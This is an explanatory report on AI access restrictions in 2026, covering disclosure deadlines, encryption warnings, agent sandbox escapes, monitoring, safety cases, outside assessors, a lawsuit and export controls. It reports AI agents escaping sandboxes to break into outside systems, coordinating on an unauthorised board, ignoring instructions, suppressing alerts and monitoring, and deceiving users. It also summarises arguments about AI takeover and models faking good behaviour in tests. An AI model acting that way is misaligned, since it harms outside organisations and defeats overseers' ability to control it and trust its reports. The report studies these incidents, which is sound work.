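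Smaller batches of flaws seem more likely to get fixed. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* describes how the EU's cyber agency used OpenAI's models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions use, all of which now have published fixes. Poland's national response team helped to find six in the software of the router maker MikroTik, tested them on real devices and confirmed that the company's fixes stopped the attacks it had observed. OpenAI chose to publicise these successes, and ten flaws are easier to manage than 5,000. In both cases, however, the people who ran the search also followed the flaws until they were fixed.

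### Shorter disclosure deadlines

Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the maintainer privately and set a date for publishing it. The delay gives the maintainer time to prepare a patch, and the deadline discourages them from ignoring the report. On 16 November Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for flaws it reports on or after 1 January 2027.

| | Old policy | New policy |
|---|---|---|
| High-severity and critical flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
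| All other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Wait before asking an outside coordinator to step in | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Flaws that attackers are already exploiting | 7 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says the old deadline assumed that fixes take as long as people need to write them and that nobody else is likely to find the same bug. Anthropic thinks neither assumption still holds, because AI models now help write fixes and, when one model can find a bug, another is increasingly likely to find it too. The company reports seeing more rediscovery but gives no rate. Garrity's September analysis offers a little independent support, since he found 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them.

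Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for unknown flaws, gave similar reasons for shortening its own disclosure deadline. The deadline will fall from 90 days to 60 in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*.

Rediscovery weakens the case for keeping a flaw secret, because once a second party knows of the flaw, secrecy mainly keeps the software's users from learning about it. If somebody else finds a given flaw after a year on average, the chance that it stays private for 90 days is e^(−3/12), or about 78%. If the average wait is three months, the chance is about 37% for 90 days and 72% for 30 days.

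A shorter deadline does not by itself get flaws fixed. If repairs took six months on average, maintainers would fix about 39% of flaws within 90 days but only 15% within 30. To fix 39% within 30 days, they would have to work three times as fast. Anthropic offers help, including a proposed patch with each report where possible, and may grant 14 more days to a maintainer who is making progress. ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* quotes the security researcher Marcus Hutchins, who expects maintainers to burn out and give up.

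The record so far gives him some support. Anthropic had still not published serious flaws that maintainers had left open for more than 90 days, and it gave those maintainers 30 more days. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* notes that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long as the new one. The new deadlines do not cover findings that no person has reviewed, such as those from OSS Scanner, and Anthropic has not said which deadline applies to them.

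Rediscovery also limits how long restricting the model helps. A secret flaw stays safe only while outsiders lack the tools to find it, so keeping flaws secret and restricting the model stop working together. By the dashboard's counts, well over 25,000 candidates had neither passed through outside review nor gone straight to a maintainer in November. Some of these are surely real flaws, and other models will find a growing share of them. But repairing a flaw is worthwhile only because an attacker might otherwise find it.

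### The encryption warnings

Encryption takes much longer to repair than a single program. On 2 December 2026 American agencies revealed that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting the security of some encryption systems in use. The agencies urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if anyone builds a large enough one. They did not name the companies or the affected systems.

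The National Security Agency (NSA) issued one statement jointly with the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director, and another on its own. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) and *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, quote both statements.

| | Joint statement of the three agencies | The NSA's own statement |
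|---|---|---|
| Audience | Organisations in general | Owners, operators and vendors of the most sensitive government networks |
| How serious the threat is | The discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" | With quantum computing, "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information |
| What to do | Adopt the government's post-quantum standards as soon as possible | "Immediately accelerate" the move, and remove several unapproved methods |

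The two statements differ in tone but do not contradict each other. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later, so an attack that is years away can still threaten a message sent today. For example, an embassy might send a file at the end of 2029 that must stay secret for ten years. If somebody keeps a copy and breaks the encryption in 2035, the file is exposed, even if the embassy switched to a better method in 2030.

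The agencies did not disclose how strong the attacks are or whether anyone could carry them out with existing computers. The NSA told operators to remove some methods that are widely used to secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. None of these methods is approved for national security systems, and the NSA did not claim that anyone had broken them. It also proposed 3,072-bit RSA, a larger version of a long-established method, as a stopgap, which suggests that it does not consider RSA as a whole broken.

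The companies' identities are also unconfirmed. *OpenAI, Anthropic and six other firms back faster encryption upgrades* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that the Financial Times traced the warnings to private findings at OpenAI and Anthropic. The US official who spoke to the Wall Street Journal declined to name the companies, but said the warning concerned a different discovery from one Anthropic had published two days earlier.

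That published discovery concerned the new methods themselves. Unreleased Claude models had found a quantum algorithm that, in theory, solves some of the mathematical problems behind two post-quantum standards faster than earlier algorithms. It is faster only for keys much longer than anyone uses, and at real key sizes it is far slower than existing attacks. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic wrote that the result has no practical consequences today but lowers its long-term confidence in one of the mathematical structures that both standards use. Before publishing, Anthropic showed drafts to outside cryptographers and the government. The NSA kept recommending the two standards.

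Anthropic published this finding, but the agencies and companies behind the warning have kept theirs secret. Publishing lets other experts check a result, as they did with Anthropic's, but it also helps attackers find the weakness. Secrecy harms defenders less here than it would with an ordinary software flaw, because an organisation can replace its old encryption without knowing which part is weak, whereas a maintainer cannot patch a bug without knowing where it is. However, the organisation cannot tell which systems to replace first. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the NSA therefore also asked for "cryptographic agility", the ability to swap one method for another quickly if new weaknesses appear.

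Eight large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the government's advice the same day. Three days later, Ma (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that the two AI developers had moved up their own switch to the new methods by several years and were restricting access to cryptographic research. One reason they gave was that "American labs are not the only research labs", which suggests that they do not expect the restriction to hold for long. An executive order from June gives federal agencies until 2035 to complete the same switch.

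## What changes when the contained system can act on its own?

Hosting and trusted access limit who can use a model. They help less with an AI agent, a model that does tasks by using tools, for example to run code or open web pages, without a person choosing each step. Developers test agents in technical sandboxes so that mistakes affect nothing outside the test. In 2026, agents got out of several of these sandboxes and into other organisations' computers.

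### Agents and microbes

The virus at Pirbright probably escaped passively, through a cracked pipe. But an agent's training rewards it for completing tasks, so when the permitted methods fail, it may try others, including some that lead out of the sandbox. If each attempt had a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a gap, 10,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of revealing at least one.

Contained systems probably try to get out most often when a task seems impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company's account of a breach in July, reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) in the test that led to the breach. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board they had improvised without permission. The board also let one agent's discovery spread to the others.

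A sandbox must also connect to something to be useful. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), most of them at Google DeepMind, use "permeability" for how much events inside a sandbox can affect the outside world, and the reverse. Their sandboxes are markets in which AI agents trade with one another, not test machines. They argue that a fully sealed market would be useless because agents eventually have to deal with people and ordinary businesses. A designer can still reduce the permeability, for example by giving agents their own currency and controlling how it converts into money.

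Tomašev and colleagues also distinguish designed sandboxes from accidental ones. They expect a large and highly permeable agent economy to emerge if nobody plans one, and no single participant could then close it off. A test sandbox has one operator, who should be able to decide how permeable it is, but it may have accidental openings that the operator doesn't know about.

An opening in the containment can let an agent out to harm other people's systems, or let in information that spoils the test. In July some agents reached the internet and read the published description of the test they were taking, so their scores no longer measured only their skill.

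Developers also tend to test agents with fewer safeguards than the public versions have, to learn what the model can do. OpenAI did this in July and later found that the software and instructions surrounding ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure during this test more than 100-fold. Even that reduction may not be enough over thousands of runs, because small chances add up, as they do across many laboratories.

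Agents are easier to contain than microbes in one respect, because they stop when their operator turns off the computers they run on. But shutting them down does not undo what they have already done. During the July breach, agents copied some private test data into a public dataset, where anyone could have saved a copy.

### The 2026 incidents

In July, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and wrongly assumed that its tests had found every serious weakness.

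OpenAI had also received warnings. In late May, about six weeks before the breach, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and the internet. The managers who dealt with a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its importance. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own security alert.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The testers had misconfigured the environments, so the isolation they relied on did not exist. According to a headline on the technology site ITPro, configuration errors by one testing firm, Irregular, caused incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI confirmed in August that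 Irregular had made such an error in a test of OpenAI's models. When several developers rely on the same firm, one kind of mistake can compromise all their sandboxes, just as a faulty inactivation method could affect many laboratories.

OpenAI's August statement also covers an incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given agents internet access to imitate the conditions of a real attack. The agents were not isolated, so the incident was not a failure of isolation. The mistake was presumably to assume that the agents would keep to the test once online.

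ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* also lists agents getting into an Australian government website among the cases that companies admitted after the Hugging Face breach. California alleges that OpenAI's models obtained non-public data from Australian government sites in June, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If that date is right, this happened before the July breach but became public only after it, so the absence of known incidents was poor evidence that the sandboxes were working.

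On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its defences, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI noticed quickly this time, but California alleges that the training run continued for two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, the faulty assumption was that detecting a problem would be enough to stop it.

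These failures suggest four requirements for a sandbox whose results people can trust. Someone has to check the isolation, an escape must not give access to much, the operator must be able to stop the agents in time, and outsiders must be able to verify the operator's claims.

### Checking the isolation

After the September escape, OpenAI suspended training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked.

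During the pause, OpenAI instructed teams of its own agents to try to break out of its research environment. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and configuration errors that let them reach the live internet, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. OpenAI fixed these before resuming. One flaw was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that other companies' software also uses, so a sandbox's isolation depends partly on code that its operator did not write.

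Using agents to test the sandbox makes sense because they search for gaps much as the contained agents would. OpenAI found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" without its monitors noticing, but this does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit.

The number of runs matters here too. If 3,000 attempts to break out all fail, up to one in 1,000 future attempts might still succeed, by the rule of three. A training run with a million such attempts could have 1,000 escapes. A more capable model may also find gaps that an earlier one missed, so an operator has to repeat the check for each new model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes this kind of testing as continuous.

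### Limiting what an escape can reach

A check can miss something, so the operator also needs to limit the damage from an escape. In its November policy, OpenAI concludes that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. It now trains its leading models without live internet access, restricts what each sandbox can do, runs each sandbox inside a separate virtual machine, and cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet.

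Several barriers help most when they fail for different reasons. If each of three barriers fails independently once in 100 attempts, all three fail together once in a million. If a flaw in a service they share defeats all three once in 1,000 attempts, the overall risk is about 1,000 times higher. The July breach involved shared infrastructure, so OpenAI had reason to remove potentially vulnerable shared services as well as add barriers.

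Tight limits also make a test less informative, because an agent that has never had live internet access may behave differently once it does. OpenAI therefore moves models from sandboxed research to use by its own staff and then to outside customers, with a safety review before each step. Late in that process, it cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the model deceived users more than its predecessor did and sometimes used outside tools without asking, even when that might be unsafe. Staged release worked as intended here, although the problem appeared only after OpenAI had trained the model.

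### Stopping the agents

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, on models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says the pause did not cover all research, training or products. The company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs.

OpenAI also suspended research in which its leading models could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company assessed each workload before letting it resume under stronger isolation and tighter network limits. It also extended its automatic monitoring, which adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

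Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For the most serious alerts, staff should then pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. A pause could therefore begin as late as an hour after the concern surfaces.

IBTimes UK reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents in the July breach took between the 9th and the 13th. Spread evenly over those five days, that is about 147 an hour, so roughly 150 actions could take place before a pause under the new rules. At the same pace, the two hours that California alleges in September would have allowed nearly 300, though that incident involved a single agent, which would probably have worked more slowly.

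OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the comparison isn't a fair test because the company improved its monitoring after learning from the incident. Agents can also interfere with monitoring. California's complaint cites an October report in which OpenAI described agents, already in use inside the company, that could suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

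### Safety cases

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argues that developers should have to document a run's safety, ideally in a safety case, before continuing any reinforcement learning on a leading model. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. OpenAI applies the idea to training, before anyone has decided to deploy the system, and says it has not reached its goal of making safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

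*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜), a Chinese news summary, describes OpenAI's safety rules for training runs. Someone from another team writes a report arguing against the safety case, and the training team has to answer it. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. If a new security flaw undermines the safety case, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect.

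Because the automatic pause needs no human decision, it addresses the failure California alleges in September better than the 30-minute rule does. The veto is less reliable, since everyone who holds one works for the company. A safety case also depends on its evidence. OpenAI could have written one for the July sandbox, citing tests the sandbox had passed.

OpenAI has since proposed similar checks for the whole industry. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary on the site ai-today.org, reports that developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold before going further. The proposal does not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass the check.

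### Checks by outsiders

OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the July incident. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that the company asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. The first message on the agents' board dates from 12 May, eight weeks before that period, and the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters on 19 July, after it ended.

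The investigators had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. In a separate review, METR and Redwood found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed those affecting its production safeguards, but by 22 October they had not verified the fixes.

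On 16 November OpenAI announced four outside assessors. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares the terms.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
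| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised assessors "employee-like access", but critics say these terms fall well short of that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. Apollo can talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance.

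Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for outside investigators of the July incident, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI had recently fired him, and Mother Jones, another critic, has a parent company that is suing OpenAI, so neither is neutral. But the published terms support their main point. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

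The four assessments should still produce useful evidence about how models behave and how well OpenAI tests them. But thezvi notes that none of them examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The September allegation raises that question, because a two-hour delay would be a procedural failure that testing the model could not reveal.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on the day the company announced the assessors. The lawsuit alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, in breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, and that its unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had made only 27 incidents public. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports and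 is not a count of successful attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI's reply that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that "every major AI lab" has identified. A widespread problem would not excuse a misleading statement, but a company that searches its records and reports what it finds may look worse than one that never searches. OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity since July and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

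The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two named defendants would owe up to $400,000 in total. The court could count violations differently, but for a company of OpenAI's size, the ordered changes would probably matter more than the fine.

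## Who pays for restriction, and who decides?

Even when a restricted technology doesn't leak, people who would have benefited from it have to wait, and somebody has to decide who gets it first. AI developers mostly made that decision themselves until June 2026, when the US government also began making it, under unpublished rules.

### Who waits for the benefits

Trusted access usually starts with organisations that a developer already knows or can easily check, and these tend to be large and in rich countries. Project Glasswing, for example, began with some of the largest technology companies. A small hospital in a poor country may run much of the same software but cannot use the model to check that software for flaws.

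Users lose more by waiting when a technology goes out of date quickly. If a model stays near the frontier for a year, a user who gets access four months late misses a third of that year.

Restriction also burdens people who have access. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set Fable 5's filters to block many harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. It later tightened the filters further, which interrupted more routine coding and debugging. Anthropic also began keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to study attacks on the safeguards. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the data policy has real drawbacks with customers.

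Defenders of restriction reply that access widens over time and that developers or governments can reserve places for people who would otherwise get access last. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs the cybersecurity agency CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including the most capable models "where appropriate". However, the order does not set a number of places, and a hospital also needs staff who can act on what a model finds.

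Access does not always widen evenly. When the government allowed Mythos 5 back into use on 26 June, US organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still negotiating access for Glasswing's foreign members.

Reserved places for researchers can also make them dependent on the companies they study. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, notes that private owners hold nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power, and that academics who rely on company partnerships for computing let those partnerships shape their research questions. Researchers would still depend on the companies even if a neutral body chose them.

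### Power and public knowledge

Restriction can also concentrate power, because the people with access have abilities that others lack and may not know about. *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, makes this case for AI. It warns that an AI system might seize control, either for goals that no human has or on behalf of a few people.

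The argument depends on when anyone could still prevent an AI takeover. A company first uses a model internally for AI research, and the model helps build a more capable successor. After several rounds, a successor could take over if the company released it, so the obvious plan is to test each model and hold back any dangerous one.

The author thinks this plan acts too late, because the model that did the research has already shaped its successor's goals. A very capable system might also fake good behaviour in tests, outmanoeuvre the people who want to hold it back, or escape. Competition would push the company towards release. The longer the company delays each public release, the less the public and legislators know about what AI can do.

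The essay therefore tentatively recommends against delaying public release unless developers also slow down development and internal use. For models that can nearly or fully automate AI research, it proposes reversing the usual order, so that developers release the models publicly before using them internally for that research.

One reply is that a developer can give early access to selected safety researchers, officials and businesses. The author agrees that this provides some of the benefits but guesses that it misses most of them, because only wide use shows what a model can do and makes society aware of it.

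Another reply is that the danger of misuse may outweigh the loss. The author's answer depends on the period:

- Over weeks or months, delay probably reduces misuse.
- Over roughly one to five years, the effect is unclear. Wide release reveals risks and lets more defenders prepare, and a sudden jump after a long delay could catch them unready.
- In the longer run, delay is probably harmful, because the worst weapons may be ones that future AI systems invent. General preparedness would then matter more than defences against today's threats.

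The author thinks biological weapons may be harder to defend against than cyberattacks. But they also think a model can refuse dangerous biological requests without hindering defenders much. On this view, a filter could deal with much of the biological risk without a delay.

The essay's author thinks the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it speeds up rivals' AI research. Rivals can use a released model in their own work or distil it, which leaves less time for safety work and reduces the leader's advantage. The author guesses that the benefits of release still outweigh the downsides but does not estimate either.

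People can accept much of this argument and still favour some delays. The author thinks Anthropic should have released Claude Mythos Preview soon after training it, because it posed no significant risk of global catastrophe. But Anthropic restricted the model because of the risk of cyberattacks, which can do a lot of damage without being global catastrophes.

The public can also become aware of problems without a public release. People learned of the July breach at Hugging Face because the companies disclosed it, and an ordinary customer of the same models would probably have seen no sign of it. Compulsory disclosure might therefore provide some of the awareness that the essay expects from release. But disclosure works only if the developer notices the problem and reports it honestly, whereas users of a released model can notice unexpected behavior themselves.

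Governments, too, can concentrate power by restricting technology. In the August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, Leicht argues that states have repeatedly absorbed powerful technologies, from tanks to supercomputers, and will do the same with AI. Officials often loosen a restriction, but some of it usually stays. Leicht accepts that the security risks are real, and so calls for security measures that also distribute power.

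### Use behind closed doors

A company may use its own model heavily while the public has no access to it. According to *Beware delaying public deployment*, Anthropic began using the first version of Mythos internally on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model.

The July breach and another incident that OpenAI disclosed the same week both involved unreleased models. The newsletter Transformer reports in *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* that a model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, found a way onto the internet and posted the results on the code-sharing site GitHub. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares such incidents to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who were not passengers.

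Transformer points out that a malicious employee could use a model without the public safeguards to mount a cyberattack, or pass its weights to a foreign government. A more speculative danger comes from the models themselves, which now help build their successors. In six months, the share of OpenAI's computing power used to write internal AI code grew a hundredfold. A model with bad goals could falsify or bury research results, although nobody has shown that this has happened.

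Writing for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, Toh (2026) concludes in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* that safeguards must cover risky use out of public view as well as public releases.

Release triggers most of the legal duties that the AI Futures essay lists. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the largest models must notify the authorities, test the models and reduce serious risks before selling them in Europe. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a report on a model's catastrophic risks before releasing it, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

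SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, also covers internal use. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of those assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule. They do not need the state's permission to keep using a model internally.

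Some internal use is unavoidable, because a developer has to run a model to learn whether it is safe, but the developer can choose which uses come first. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that internal use could help a company judge a model's goals, but favors starting with work that matters less than AI research. After the summer's incidents, OpenAI began requiring a review before staff can use a model. That review would allow this order if the company applied it to particular tasks.

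### When staging adds little

Staged release can also be unnecessary. If a new model is only slightly better than those already on sale, releasing it gradually makes little difference because the change is small anyway. Staging also adds little if the developer tests the model well, leaves a safety margin for abilities the tests miss, builds safeguards that resist attack, and monitors users for misuse.

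Staging is more valuable when those other measures are weak, when even a modest improvement could enable a catastrophe, or before an irreversible step such as publishing the weights.

The benefit of a limited release depends heavily on the quality of the testing before it. Suppose one model in ten has a serious flaw, and a limited release catches half of the flaws that testing missed. If testing catches 99% of flaws, the limited release prevents one flawed wide release in every 2,000 models. If testing catches only 60%, it prevents one in every 50.

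The launch of Fable 5 suggests that staging is still useful even when testing is good. Anthropic, the US and British governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before the launch on 9 June. Three days later, the US government acted on a report that Amazon researchers had found a way round them. Anthropic says the bypass was minor, but it expects that someone will eventually find one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities.

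Even perfect safeguards against misuse would not entirely replace staged deployment, because some harms come from ordinary use at scale, like the jam of waiting robotaxis in San Francisco, and tests of individual requests would not reveal them.

### Publicity and rivals

A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also advertising how capable the model is. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads Trump's council of science and technology advisers, complained on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive had alarmed Washington in April by presenting Mythos as a cyber weapon. He conceded that there was "some truth to it", according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). He did not say that Anthropic had raised the alarm to win customers.

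The danger could be real even if a company had a commercial motive for restriction, so it matters whether outsiders can check the company's claim. They could only partly do so for Mythos, because most of the people who could have tested Bruce Schneier's doubts about its abilities had no access. Restriction therefore makes a company's claims about its model harder to check, whatever its motive. Independent testers with access could reduce this problem if they were free to publish.

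Restraint by one company may also lead its customers to switch to a less careful rival. Suppose a careful company's model would do 10 units of harm if it were on general sale, and a rival's model would do 30 units if it served the same customers. If the careful company holds back and 40% of those customers go to the rival, the harm is 0.4 × 30 = 12 units, which is more than the 10 units from a release. With these numbers, restraint reduces harm only if fewer than a third of the customers switch.

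NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports a similar complaint from some critics of the government's June action against the two models, who argued that the shutdown gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. The shutdown lasted 19 days, about a sixth of the four-month gap that Epoch AI estimates between closed and open-weight models. Anthropic's lost sales were a clearer cost than any narrowing of the technical gap, which may have been less than 19 days because the order did not stop Anthropic's research.

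Rules that bind every developer in a country would prevent careful companies from losing business to careless ones there. Anthropic has asked for such rules, but they would not bind foreign rivals unless other governments adopted them too.

### The June 2026 restrictions

The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary system for the government to examine advanced models before release, and gave agencies 60 days to work out the details. The NSA would develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities with other agencies, and its director would decide which models were "covered frontier models". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days and help it choose the trusted partners who would get early access.

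The order's 30 days come before release to "other trusted partners", though several news reports describe them as coming before public release. A model could spend a month with the government and then more time with partners before the public got it.

The order rules out using this system to create a mandatory licence for new models. It also creates no rights that anyone could enforce against the government in court, so a developer could not rely on the order to challenge a decision.

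Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department that barred foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

According to Anthropic, the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company learned that the concern was about the Amazon report, in which researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code.

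Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but one outside expert agreed with its conclusion. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, said that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the government's action. If Anthropic and Stamos are right, leaving Fable 5 on sale would have added almost no risk.

The restriction's legal basis was also doubtful. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it needs a licence to export something. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied the restriction to foreign nationals from every country.

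The letter also treated use of the model as an export. Under American rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its weights or code. The government could reply that users can distil a model from its answers. The essay casts doubt on this reply, because giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program does not count as an export under the rules, even though a skilled person can partly reconstruct its source code. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June.

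Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control agency, defended the process before Congress in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the letter rested on the government's own risk evaluation and did not need the review by other departments that a licence application would get. He added that companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the route in the executive order. That warning makes it much harder for companies to refuse the voluntary system.

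OpenAI was the next company to face a restriction. On 26 June it launched GPT-5.6 Sol only for customers the government had cleared, about 20 at first. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent the government customer names and received feedback on them. The company called this a voluntary step at the government's request and said such a process should not become the "long-term default". OpenAI had assessed Sol as below the "Critical" cyber level.

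| | Executive order | Letter to Anthropic | Request to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | Presidential order; voluntary for developers | Export-control rules; compulsory | Informal request |
| Published criteria | None; the test is classified | None | None |
| Way to appeal | No enforceable rights under the order | Negotiation or a lawsuit | None published |
| Company's response | Anthropic and OpenAI worked with the government on the new system | Complied but disputed the evidence | Agreed, as a short-term step |
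| How it ended | Agencies finished the framework in August | The government lifted it on 30 June | General release after about two weeks |

The models returned to general release through negotiation. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. It also promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, faster warnings about misuse, and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 went back on sale on 1 July, and OpenAI's limit on GPT-5.6 ended after two weeks, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026).

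The new filter may have reduced a risk that was already small, or it may mainly have been a concession to get the order lifted. Outsiders cannot tell which, because the government did not publish its assessment. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026) quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his department had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Licensing systems grant approval, but the government had said in the June order that it was not creating one.

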